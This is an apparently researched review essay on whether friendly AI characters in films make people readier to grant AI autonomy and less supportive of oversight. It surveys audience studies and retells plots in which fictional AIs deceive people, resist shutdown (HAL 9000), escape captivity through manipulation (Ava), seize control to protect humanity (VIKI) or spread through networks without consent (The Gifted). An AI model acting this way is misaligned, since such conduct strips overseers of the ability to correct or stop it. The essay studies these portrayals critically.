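# Whether benevolent AI characters in popular media make people more willing to grant AI autonomy

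## The claim, its terms and the steps it depends on

Audiences are fond of some of the intelligent machines in films, series, books and games, such as the rubbish-collecting robot in Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), the android officer Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and the inflatable nurse Baymax in Disney's *Big Hero 6*. One claim is that people who have grown fond of friendly fictional machines will more readily let real artificial intelligence (AI) systems act on their own, and will be less keen to have anyone supervise them. A milder version appears in research on robots. In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) suggested that characters who win an audience's sympathy may help real robots find a place in society.

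The claim predicts that someone who watched *WALL-E* many times as a child and now sets up a "dot", OpenAI's personal AI agent, will let it do more unasked and check on it less than an otherwise similar person who never cared for the film. An agent is a program that takes actions, such as searching the web or editing files, as well as answering questions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Shopping has a stricter rule. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, though OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

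Researchers cannot observe the same viewer both with and without the film, so they compare groups of people. They have mostly measured something other than the permissions those people give an AI agent.

### Benevolent AI characters

A benevolent AI character is a fictional machine that the story shows to mean well towards people and that the story's creators want audiences to like. A character can mean well without being likeable, or be likeable without meaning well, and even one that is both can turn out to be wrong. WALL-E means well, viewers like him, and he turns out to be right, because the seedling he looks after shows that people can return to Earth. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of Americans about 15 films, series and games, in which respondents rated *WALL-E*'s portrayal of AI as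 positive more often than any other.

Other characters have some of these properties without the others. The AI in the action film *Atlas* (2024) tries to kill half of humanity to stop the species from destroying itself, an aim that the news site Verdict describes as arguably altruistic. Ultron, who tries to wipe out mankind in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, is a villain on any ordinary reading, yet he is on Banks's list of the characters who most commonly received the highest sympathy ratings. So is the Terminator, who is a killer in his first film and a bodyguard in his second. A high sympathy score is therefore weak evidence that viewers thought a character meant well.

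Good intentions are a reason not to fear that an AI will betray us, and charm is a reason to enjoy its company, but only consistently good judgement is a reason to let it act without asking permission. A viewer who sees kindness and good judgement together in film after film may start to infer one from the other.

### Two senses of autonomy

Delegated autonomy is permission for a system to decide and act on a task without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's role. From the lowest level of autonomy to the highest, the user is an operator, who runs the work and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator, who shares the work; a consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads; an approver, who only signs off;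 or an observer, who only watches.

Autonomy in this sense is a design choice and does not follow from ability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can run all day without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy and low agency.

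People grant AI different amounts of autonomy depending on the task and the kind of control involved, and a single survey question about "letting AI act independently" would miss these differences. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they gave it wide freedom on advisory and low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others, such as sending an email. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, participants distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out, how far it should lead and where human authority should remain. In their written answers they leaned towards "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final decision.

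Self-determination, by contrast, is a right or standing for an AI to run its own affairs, for instance to refuse orders or resist a shutdown. *Blade Runner* (1982) is about this kind of autonomy rather than about letting an AI do tasks such as booking a flight. Its replicants, artificial people with a four-year lifespan, begin to ask why they should have to die so soon. Fast Company (2025) draws from the film the question of whether androids that love, suffer and fear should be treated more like humans.

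A person can favour either kind of autonomy and reject the other. Someone may let an AI assistant order groceries unasked and see nothing wrong with deleting it. A *Star Trek* fan may believe that nobody should dismantle Data against his will, and still insist on reading every email a chatbot drafts. Delegated autonomy lasts only as long as the user allows it, whereas self-determination would limit what the user may do. Fiction often mixes the two. In *Her* (2013), the operating system Samantha starts by sorting a man's correspondence and, according to an overview of AI films in The Conversation, ends by moving beyond matter.

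### What studies tend to measure instead

Most of the relevant research measures whether people like a machine, trust it, want to buy one or favour AI in general. People can hold any of these attitudes without being willing to grant AI autonomy. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 48.8% of respondents were optimistic about the future of AI, but only 26.2% would be comfortable with an AI as caretaker for themselves or a loved one. Accenture's *Consumer Pulse 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of consumers would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something on their behalf. Yet only about one in ten would let an agent complete transactions without their approval, according to Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*. Accenture is a consultancy that sells AI services, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the gap between them is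 large.

Research on organisations commonly divides a person's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* applies the same division to AI. For machines, two kinds of trust are enough. Reliability trust is the expectation that a system will do its task correctly, and sincerity trust is the expectation that it is honest and means well. A driver can fully trust a satellite navigation system to give correct directions without ever wondering whether it is sincere. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that Banks used for a robot, covers both kinds. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such questionnaires, notes that this one also lets people skip any item that makes no sense for the machine they are rating. The review cautions against inferring trust from questions about competence alone.

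Friendly fiction might affect sincerity trust more than trust in competence, since WALL-E's good nature is no evidence that a dot will book the right flight. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* removed "well-intentioned" from its list of trustworthiness items because the word overlapped with its measure of a robot's warmth. Otherwise, a finding that people trust warm robots might partly have meant that they had answered the same question twice. *Trusting Robocop*, a study of a security robot, comes closer to testing delegation because it measured people's intention to rely on the robot separately from their view of its ability, benevolence and integrity. But people risk no money by stating an intention on a questionnaire, as they would by letting an AI make purchases for them.

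Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine. When the trait is a mental capacity, researchers often call this mind attribution. People can attribute intentions to a machine and fear it for that reason, so mind attribution does not imply approval.

Oversight is people's power to inspect, correct, restrict or stop an AI system. They can have this power in daily use, through a dot's pause function for example, or by law, through a duty to let inspectors examine a system. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats levels of autonomy as oversight controls because they determine where the checkpoints in a workflow are and who is responsible for a decision. People can delegate more to a system and still oversee it actively. In a study of a coding agent summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s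 Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted the agent more often.

Permissions can also widen without any change in users' attitudes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a switch from asking users to approve each action to an automated check that blocks risky ones. The new setting became the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026. Users had already been approving 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A researcher who looked only at permission settings would see a jump in delegated autonomy that August, but the changed default would have caused it, not films.

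### The argument in five premises

Media researchers have several accounts of how a story could change someone's view of a real machine. Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shapes what people take to be real. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out for television in 1976, and Banks applies it to robots, suggesting that the effect should be strongest on people who have never dealt with one. Transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story, which psychologists think weakens resistance to what the story implies. Nader and colleagues cite evidence that more immersed viewers form beliefs more in line with the narrative and think better of its protagonist, but add that viewers can and do resist.

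A narrative template is a familiar plot pattern, such as the loyal helper or the false friend, that people use to interpret a new case. Templates may matter most when a real AI system says that it is safe, means well or will not hurt anyone (a self-report of harmlessness). One person who hears this may think of Baymax, and another of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The claim about autonomy depends on five premises, not just on a mechanism, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

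1. **People meet benevolent AI characters and remember them.** This would fail if audiences mostly encountered hostile machines, or if the friendly ones left no impression. An inability to name characters would count against it only in part, because a forgotten film may still have had an influence.
2. **Stories change people's views of real machines.** Large, well-run experiments in which a story about a machine left opinions of real machines where they were would tell against this. So would evidence that viewers file robots under fantasy and judge products by experience.
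3. **Friendly characters in particular raise liking, mind attribution and trust.** The rival explanation is familiarity. Banks mentions the possibility that frequent exposure to robot characters improves attitudes whatever the characters are like. If stories about menacing robots raised trust as much as stories about kind ones, benevolence would be doing no work.
4. **Liking, mind attribution and trust turn into willingness to grant autonomy.** The refuting case is a group of people who come to like and trust a machine more and then give it exactly the permissions they would have given it before. Delegated autonomy and self-determination need separate tests here, since sympathy might move one and leave the other alone.
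5. **Friendly characters lower support for oversight.** Equal or greater support for inspection, limits and off-switches among people who had seen such characters would refute this, even if the same people delegated more.

The first four premises build on one another, and if any of them is false, the argument for greater willingness to grant autonomy fails. The further conclusion that support for oversight falls needs its own evidence. A viewer could delegate freely because strong rules are in place, just as airline passengers can relax on a flight and still want safety inspectors.

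### What different kinds of study can show

In a correlational survey, researchers ask people about two or more things and check whether the answers are related. This can establish a pattern in a large and varied sample, but not what causes it. Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people and found more optimism about AI among those who thought that entertainment media depict it realistically. Films may have made these respondents more optimistic, or optimists may find hopeful films more believable. A third factor, such as age, gender or education, may also influence both answers, since younger, male and more educated respondents were more optimistic in the same survey.

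A recall study is a survey that includes a memory task. Banks asked participants to name up to nine robot characters from print, screen and games and to rate how good and how sympathetic each one was. Participants then watched a video of a real robot and judged it. This method identifies the characters that come readily to mind, which a question about viewing hours would miss. It does not measure how much robot fiction people have consumed, and it does not rule out that some people are simply warmer towards everything, fictional or real. Banks therefore says that the study cannot support a definitive causal conclusion.

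A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to a friendly robot story or to a comparison group. If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them is very probably due to the story. Comparison with no story shows only that a story had an effect, while comparison with a hostile or neutral robot story isolates the effect of the friendliness. Experiments tend to use one short text or clip and to measure opinions minutes afterwards. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up with or without films like *WALL-E*, so this method is of little use for studying cultivation over many years.

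The size of an effect matters as much as whether it exists, and the usual measures of size are easy to misread. Nader and colleagues describe people who found media portrayals realistic as 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic about AI. Their counts show that 2.8 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. Among respondents who took a side on both questions, 300 of the 362 who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic (83%), compared with 77 of the 121 who did not (64%).

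"Variance explained" is the share of the differences between people on one measure that is associated with their differences on another. For a simple correlation *r*, the share is *r*². Banks combined the ratings of remembered characters into one score and the reactions to the real robot into another, weighting both to make the scores correlate as strongly as possible. Even then, the squared correlation was 0.07, so the scores shared 7% of their variance. The same paper also reports 77.5% "of variance shared", but this must be a different quantity, because another of its statistics implies that the whole model leaves about 91% of the variance unexplained. Most likely, 77.5% is the portion of this small overall relationship that the main pair of scores captured.

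A share of 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. If both scores follow a bell curve, 58 or 59 of every 100 people who feel warmer than average towards the characters would also feel warmer than average towards the robot, compared with 50 by chance. This tendency is real but too weak to predict well what any one viewer will think.

An indirect, or mediated, effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose that a friendly story raises liking for a robot by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that each extra point of liking goes with 0.2 points more willingness to let the robot act alone. The indirect effect through liking is the product, 0.1 points. Such products shrink quickly with each added step. If three links in a chain each have a correlation of 0.3, and nothing else connects the two ends, the overall correlation is less than 0.03.

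An indirect effect can also exist when the total effect is zero. If the same story made the robot seem childlike, and that lowered willingness by 0.1 points, the two effects would cancel out and people would grant it no more autonomy than before. The claim about benevolent characters concerns the total effect. Even in an experiment, the link between liking and willingness is usually still a correlation. Only the story was assigned at random, so the people who liked the robot most may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

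## Which AI characters audiences meet and remember

Counts of films show a more even mix of friendly and hostile AI characters than many people assume. The title of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) states the common view. If that view were right, the first premise would be doubtful, since few viewers would have a friendly machine to grow fond of.

### How common friendly machines are

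The largest count is *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant. It used a model trained to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries, find those with an AI character and label that character as humanity's friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films of this decade. It has been villainous about half the time, and that share has stayed level for seventy years. The newsletter doesn't report checking the model's labels against a human reader's, and a single label doesn't suit films such as *Terminator 2*, which has both a heroic AI and an evil one. Still, the error would have to be very large for AI to be villainous almost always. The other half may not all be benevolent, since an AI character can be neither kind nor cruel.

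Oliveira and Yadollahi also found many friendly machines when they analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, which are robots made to interact with people. The films portrayed robots as either extremely sociable or violent and destructive, with the sociable ones slightly more common. The robots' relations with humans tended towards friendship or antagonism. A sample of social robots probably contains fewer faceless systems like Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, so it may overrepresent friendly machines.

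*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) covers 108 robots from 134 popular films and series. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners. The researchers classed 15% of their cases as "freedmen", robots that begin in service and leave their assigned task during the story. Some of the coding is debatable. For example, they list Samantha from *Her* as remaining in service to the end, although she leaves her owner. Nearly all the films were in English, and the researchers regret the absence of Japanese animation.

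In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by vocabulary. They named one group "antagonist", which made up 27% of the classified text, and another "support", which made up 22%. These percentages are weak evidence of how many fictional AIs mean well, because they are shares of text rather than characters, and the "support" group consists mainly of *Star Wars* plots. Its typical words include "ship", "rebel", "falcon" and "reactor".

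None of these counts weights films by audience size, so a flop can count as much as a hit. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) came closer to what people watch by choosing nine feature films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each. Nine films are too few for percentages, but they showed a pattern relevant to the two senses of autonomy. Threat gave way to coexistence especially in films that kept violence limited and gave the AI a part in a plot about care or management. Rebellious AIs tended to be independent, with human-like general intelligence, and to appear in very violent films. A viewer who absorbed this pattern might warm to machines with a job to do but still be wary of machines that run their own affairs.

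On-screen friendships between people and AI also rarely extend to trust between people and machines in general. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), a study by students in Warsaw, found very few stories in Western science fiction about a world where people and machines trust each other.

### What comes to mind when people picture the future

The premise requires audiences to remember AI characters as well as meet them. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) investigated which stories people draw on when they think about AI. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They held half of the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students studied STEM subjects or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

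The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. The separation matters because people can picture a robot war in detail and still be confident that it will never happen.

In Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, students described bad futures as stories about uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. Many named *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*, and about a third used a title as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly brief and abstract, with better healthcare, more security and less housework. The interviews contained only a few explicit references to positive science fiction, to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and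 *Her*. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to imagine. The researchers call this asymmetry an "imagination gap".

Science fiction came up unprompted in 50 of the 60 interviews. Eight students said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up spontaneously. Mentioning a film is weak evidence of influence, because a well-known title is also a convenient way to make a point. But the stories do reach people who never watch them. One student said that *Terminator* had influenced him although he had not seen it, and another knew about machine takeovers from jokes on the internet.

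Students' expectations were much calmer. Most thought that the films exaggerated a real problem. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Students tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away and to think modest improvements in everyday comfort achievable. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom. Students in the second wave relied more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT, but the two waves consisted of different people, which may explain some of the change.

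The sample is small and unrepresentative. The students' Hungarian nationality may matter less than it seems, since no specifically Hungarian science fiction came up and they drew on the same Western films as audiences elsewhere. Their age and education are a bigger concern. The study also had no comparison group without science fiction, so it is unclear whether films caused the gap. Disasters may simply be easier to describe than a well-run society.

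Another difficulty is that the interviewers asked about futures, while the premise is about characters. Kind machines often appear in stories set in terrible worlds. One student, describing a bad future, spoke of people "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". She was referring to the film's idle humans and did not mention its robot, though she may have loved the robot as a child. Asking people to name robot characters, as Banks did, tests the premise more directly.

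When the students did imagine machines acting on their own for people's benefit, they mostly thought of household devices. One student began with robot vacuum cleaners and smart homes. Another expected that people would "obviously" delegate washing up, cooking and cleaning to robots. These examples give machines only very limited autonomy, and they draw more on appliances than on fictional characters like Data or Baymax.

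The first premise therefore holds only in part, because audiences meet many friendly machines but these students did not readily think of them when considering AI's future. If benevolent characters do influence people, they would have to do so without people consciously using them as examples, or in situations closer to the films, such as a conversation with a polite assistant.

### Four plots and their lessons

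Hermann (2023) argues that writers who want to tell dramatic stories need certain types of AI, such as humanoid robots and almighty systems. Software that books flights correctly offers little drama. Fictional machines therefore tend to have far more independence than the products people own, and the plot shows the consequences.

The loyal helper cares for people and sides with them under pressure. WALL-E has worked unsupervised for centuries, clearing rubbish on an abandoned Earth, when he finds a seedling. On the starship where the remaining humans live, the autopilot, AUTO, tries to get rid of the plant because an old secret order forbids a return to Earth. WALL-E and another robot, EVE, defy AUTO, and the captain switches it off by hand. The dangerous machine is the one that follows its orders, which is a point in favour of robots that think for themselves, but the ending also depends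 on a human being able to switch a machine off. WALL-E barely speaks, so viewers judge him by what he does.

GERTY, the talkative computer in *Moon* (2009), looks after Sam Bell, the only worker at a lunar mine, and on the company's behalf conceals from him that he is a clone. It becomes a real friend only by working against the company, when it later gives Sam access to the records that prove he is a clone and suggests that he erase its memory so that the company cannot discover his escape plan. GERTY's manner is just as caring when it deceives Sam as when it helps him, so Sam cannot tell from its tone which it is doing.

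In the second template, others deny freedom to a machine that is a person. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), the scientist Bruce Maddox wants to dismantle the android Data to build more like him. Data refuses and tries to resign, and Maddox replies that Data is Starfleet's property. At the hearing, Commander Riker, who must argue Maddox's side against his own wishes, switches Data off to show that he is a machine. The judge rules that Data is not property and may choose for himself, but leaves open whether he has a soul.

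This is an argument for self-determination rather than delegated autonomy, because Data goes back to serving under a captain's orders. Viewers are likely to see the off-switch as an indignity. The hearing doesn't test whether a machine's assurances can be trusted, since nobody there suggests that Data is dangerous and his colleagues have watched him work for years.

*Blade Runner* fits the same template less easily. The replicant Roy Batty has killed people, including his maker, but at the end he saves the policeman sent to hunt him down. Peiro and colleagues quote an interpretation of the rescue as an act of compassion by one human towards another.

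The false friend offers help or affection and then betrays the person who relied on it. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 tells a television interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. HAL then reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. Two of them move out of its hearing to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips and later kills everyone aboard except Dave Bowman. While Bowman is shutting it down, HAL admits to some poor decisions and promises that its work will return to normal. The promise is not credible because HAL has already killed four people and has the most to gain from being believed. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a machine needs an off-switch it cannot block.

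In *Ex Machina*, the captive android Ava correctly warns Caleb, a young programmer who has come to test her, not to trust her maker, Nathan. She also lets Caleb believe that she cares for him. After he arranges for the doors to open, she escapes and leaves him locked inside the house. Viewers can learn from the plot that a machine can be honest about one thing in order to mislead about another.

Some viewers remember Ava for her betrayal, but Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies* lists her among the characters whom viewers see as abused or captive and hope will escape. Viewers may therefore disagree about whether Caleb should have kept her locked in or she should never have been locked up at all.

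The fourth template is the protector who takes control. In *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer VIKI must obey laws that forbid robots to harm people or let them come to harm. VIKI notices that humans wage wars and poison their planet, and concludes that robots must protect humanity from itself. It confines people to their homes and accepts that some will die. VIKI is sincere when it says this is for humanity's good, so trusting its sincerity would be justified in a narrow sense. That trust would protect nobody, because the danger comes from VIKI's judgement and its power over every new robot in the city.

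The hero's ally in the same film is Sonny, a robot whose designer made him able to disobey those laws. Sonny, WALL-E and GERTY all prove their goodness by breaking a rule or defying an authority, and turn out to be right. In *The Wild Robot* (2024), a stranded service robot likewise goes beyond its programming to raise an orphaned gosling. This pattern is the part of friendly fiction most likely to make oversight look like an obstacle, since restrictions on a good machine only get in the way. But audiences know these machines are good because the scriptwriters made them so and showed it, while someone whose AI agent has just ignored an instruction can't be sure the agent is good.

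Other recent films still use the hostile templates. Verdict describes *T.I.M.* (2023), in which a robot manservant becomes obsessed with the woman he serves and turns violent. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI villain called the Entity tries to start a nuclear war. Chris Weitz, who made the AI horror film *AfrAId* (2024), told the NZ Herald that he had grown up with "a very warm attitude" towards machine intelligence and that people were now "a bit more ambivalent".

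### Industry money for hopeful films

Technology companies have begun to pay for films about AI. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* announced a series of shorts with Range Media Partners, a talent management company. It asked for stories about the "complex relationship between humanity and AI", including its ethical dilemmas, but did not require the AI to be benevolent. Film Stories' *Google launches 'AI on screen' initiative* quotes the Los Angeles Times as saying more bluntly that the films are meant to show AI "in a less nightmarish light". The first film, *Sweetwater*, is hardly an advertisement for AI. According to Google's *AI on Screen premiere*, a grieving son comes across a holographic AI version of his dead mother and has to face what he has not resolved.

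The Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition run by the XPRIZE foundation, favors optimism more openly. Google, a partner in the competition, called for films that "envision an optimistic, technology-forward future", and one of its vice-presidents was among the four judges (XPRIZE, 2026). XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* lists the presenting sponsor as Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents to businesses. Under the rules, entries were to show hopeful visions of technology in general, so a contestant could have entered a film without any AI character.

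*Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) reports that the judges chose *The Gifted* from more than 2,500 entries. The prize includes $2.5 million to turn the idea into a feature film. In the story, an 11-year-old boy recreates his late mother's voice and essence in code, and the resulting AI spreads across the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community". In the plot as summarised, nobody asks the townspeople whether they want an AI in their networks. VIKI also looked after people without their consent, but *The Gifted* presents the AI's care as a happy ending.

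## Whether people who watch more science fiction think better of AI

Paying for hopeful films about technology makes most sense if films can change what audiences think of real machines. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from surveys that compare people who know a lot of science fiction with people who know little. The results conflict. Heavier viewers were slightly more afraid of AI in one large American survey and about as supportive of it as anyone else in another, while two smaller studies found that people who knew more robot films felt better about robots. All of these links are weak, and none shows by itself that people saw the films before they formed their attitudes.

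### How viewing could change an opinion

Cultivation happens as a viewer sees similar robots in many stories and features that keep occurring together become linked in memory. Each repetition makes them easier to recall together. When the viewer later meets a real robot or answers a question about one, some resemblance brings up these associations, and the viewer judges the robot by them without asking where they came from. Banks gives the example of someone who has repeatedly seen silver, humanoid robots behave violently and so may expect violence from a real silver humanoid that has done nothing threatening.

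The direction of the effect depends on the content. If about half of all film AIs are villains, the effects of friendly and hostile characters may cancel out in someone who watches everything. Cultivation, the effect of long-term viewing on beliefs, should produce warmth towards AI mainly in people whose viewing leans towards friendly machines. The effect is also generally weak. Across 406 samples gathered since the 1970s, the average correlation between viewing and beliefs is about 0.11, or roughly 1% of the variance, and it is stronger for television viewing as a whole than for a single genre.

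Transportation can change a viewer's beliefs in one sitting. A viewer who follows events closely, pictures them and feels for the characters has little attention left to question what the story implies. The viewer may keep the implied belief after the film, for instance that a machine which cares for people can be left to work unsupervised. Some media researchers combine the two theories, arguing that absorbed viewers enjoy the genre more and so watch more of it, and that each new story strengthens the associations formed by earlier ones. Someone who watches just as many films but more critically should change less.

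David Kirby, who studies science in film, offers a more specific version of the rival explanation, familiarity. He argues that films act as prototypes because they show large audiences a technology that works and that somebody needs. Brewer and Cuddy build on this idea in *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* One of their examples is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality that nevertheless made people enthusiastic about developing it. By the same logic, *The Terminator* could make intelligent machines seem possible and exciting even while it shows them killing people. On this account, people who have seen more science fiction of any kind should think better of AI. Most surveys have asked only how much science fiction people have seen in total.

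### Viewing habits and opinions of AI

The questions closest to delegated autonomy come from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which 1,541 adults completed in May 2015. On a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), they rated their fear of robots that make their own decisions and take their own actions, of robots replacing workers, of artificial intelligence, and of people trusting AI to do work. The average was 1.93, just short of "slightly afraid", and about 26% were classed as afraid or very afraid. People who watched more science fiction were more fearful, but the correlation was only 0.06. Viewing explained 0.4% of the variation in fear beyond what sex, age, education, income and employment explained.

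Even this small result is hard to interpret. The question about viewing covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction, so someone who watched a lot of vampire series but had never seen a robot film would count as a heavy viewer. Fear of AI was also much more closely related to other fears than to viewing, with a correlation of 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.36 with fear of drones. Some people are more fearful than others, or more willing to admit it, and people who like frightening stories may differ from others in this way.

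*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found no clear overall link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. The researchers surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how far respondents supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether, then reversed the scores for the last question and averaged all three. In March, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored an estimated 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale than people who rarely watched it, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

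Brewer and colleagues surveyed each person twice, so they could also check whether viewing habits in March predicted a change of opinion by the autumn. This is better evidence of an effect than a single survey gives, because it accounts for what people thought at the start. Science fiction viewing predicted no overall change, but people who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further in AI's favour than people who seldom did.

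Science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, predicted support in the autumn was 2.89 out of 4 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who did not watch the genre. Among people who ignored such news, the figures were 2.40 and 2.33. News coverage at the time was mostly favourable to AI, and the researchers suggest that it made friendly fictional machines look plausible and menacing ones exaggerated. Talking about technology had the opposite effect, with fans who did so regularly scoring 1.77 and fans who never did scoring 2.65, perhaps because frightening films give people more to talk about. The researchers had predicted the pattern for news but had made no prediction about conversation, so their explanation of that result is more speculative. Together, the combinations explained less than an additional 1% of the variance.

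Later papers sometimes describe this study as more favourable to science fiction than it was. Brewer and Cuddy list it among findings that link the genre to support for new technologies, although it found no such link for AI overall.

The films people associate with AI may reveal little about their opinion of it. When Brewer and colleagues asked in the same survey for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction. *Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times and *Star Trek* five times, yet people who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than other people. Friendly machines do better when respondents choose from a list. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 647 of the 1,222 respondents ticked "helpful robots" as an image they associated with AI, while 527 ticked "killer robots". People evidently associate both kinds of image with AI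 but think of the threatening ones first when nobody prompts them, much as the students in Budapest did.

### Technologies that nobody has used

Science fiction viewing was more clearly related to opinion when Brewer and Cuddy asked about technologies that do not exist. In February 2024, they surveyed 1,015 American adults about mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there). On a five-point scale, the most frequent science fiction viewers rated their support for mind uploading about 0.9 points higher than the least frequent viewers did, and their support for terraforming about 0.5 points higher. How much film and television people watched overall had no such link to their support.

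Science fiction has hardly made these technologies look appealing. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons uploaded minds as virtual servants. Support among fans therefore fits the idea that even grim stories make a technology attractive. But Brewer and Cuddy didn't ask which programmes people had watched, so some fans may have seen only cheerful ones.

They also tested transportation by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they usually felt in science fiction. Immersion accounted for almost all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming, but almost none of it for mind uploading. The reason for this difference is unclear. The measure is also flawed because people who watched science fiction less than a few times a month automatically received the lowest immersion score, so the score partly reflected how much people watched.

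These results may not carry over to AI. Nobody has uploaded a mind or lived on a terraformed planet, but many people now use chatbots and can judge AI from experience as well as from fiction. The surveys of attitudes to AI and robots in this section all predate ChatGPT, so any link they found between films and opinions may have weakened since.

### Believing what the films show

How believable people find science fiction may matter more than how much of it they watch. Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI, but did not measure hours of viewing. Those who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace human jobs or run surveillance on people, but so were those who named the news.

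Whether respondents found the portrayals realistic made a larger difference. Among those who took a side, 42% of those who found entertainment media realistic about AI said they could feel affection for an AI or have an emotional relationship with one, compared with 15% of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also less likely to say that AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) or carry out surveillance (45% against 59%). Their picture of AI resembles the films, in which robots have friends and enemies but seldom process personal data.

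The films' darker plots had less effect. Of those who found the portrayals realistic, 24% thought that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who did not. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but with 630 people in the two groups combined, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

If fiction makes people like robots more and overlook surveillance, it could make them less careful with real systems. The survey cannot show that fiction has this effect, because people may also find films realistic when the plots match what they already hope or fear.

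### Kind machines and cruel ones

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. They classed half of the films as positive portrayals and half as negative. Of the participants, 132 were at a London event and had bought tickets without knowing that the film would be *Blade Runner*. The others answered online. Everyone also completed the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, a standard questionnaire on unease about interacting with robots, robots' emotions and robots' influence on society.

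People who had seen more of the films had fewer negative attitudes, with a correlation of −0.28, or about 8% of the variance. This count combined films with kind and cruel robots, so the result favours familiarity as the explanation. But when Riek and colleagues examined the films one at a time, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* had a detectable link with attitudes, and all three are on the positive list.

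This is thin evidence that friendliness matters. Each of the three correlations was 0.12 or 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. A hostile film could have had almost as strong a correlation and just missed the threshold for significance. The researchers did not test whether friendly films as a group differed from hostile ones, as the claim about benevolent characters requires. Their classification is also debatable, since they put *I, Robot* on the negative list although its hero's best ally is a robot.

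*Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) avoided the problem of classifying the robots by having participants rate them. In an online survey, 433 mostly young and well-educated Europeans said which of 25 robots from 16 films and series they remembered and how positively they saw them. The researchers used the ratings to form a group of eight liked robots, including WALL-E, Data and R2-D2, and a group of nine disliked ones, including HAL 9000 and Ultron. Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator was in the disliked group, although he won sympathy from Banks's participants.

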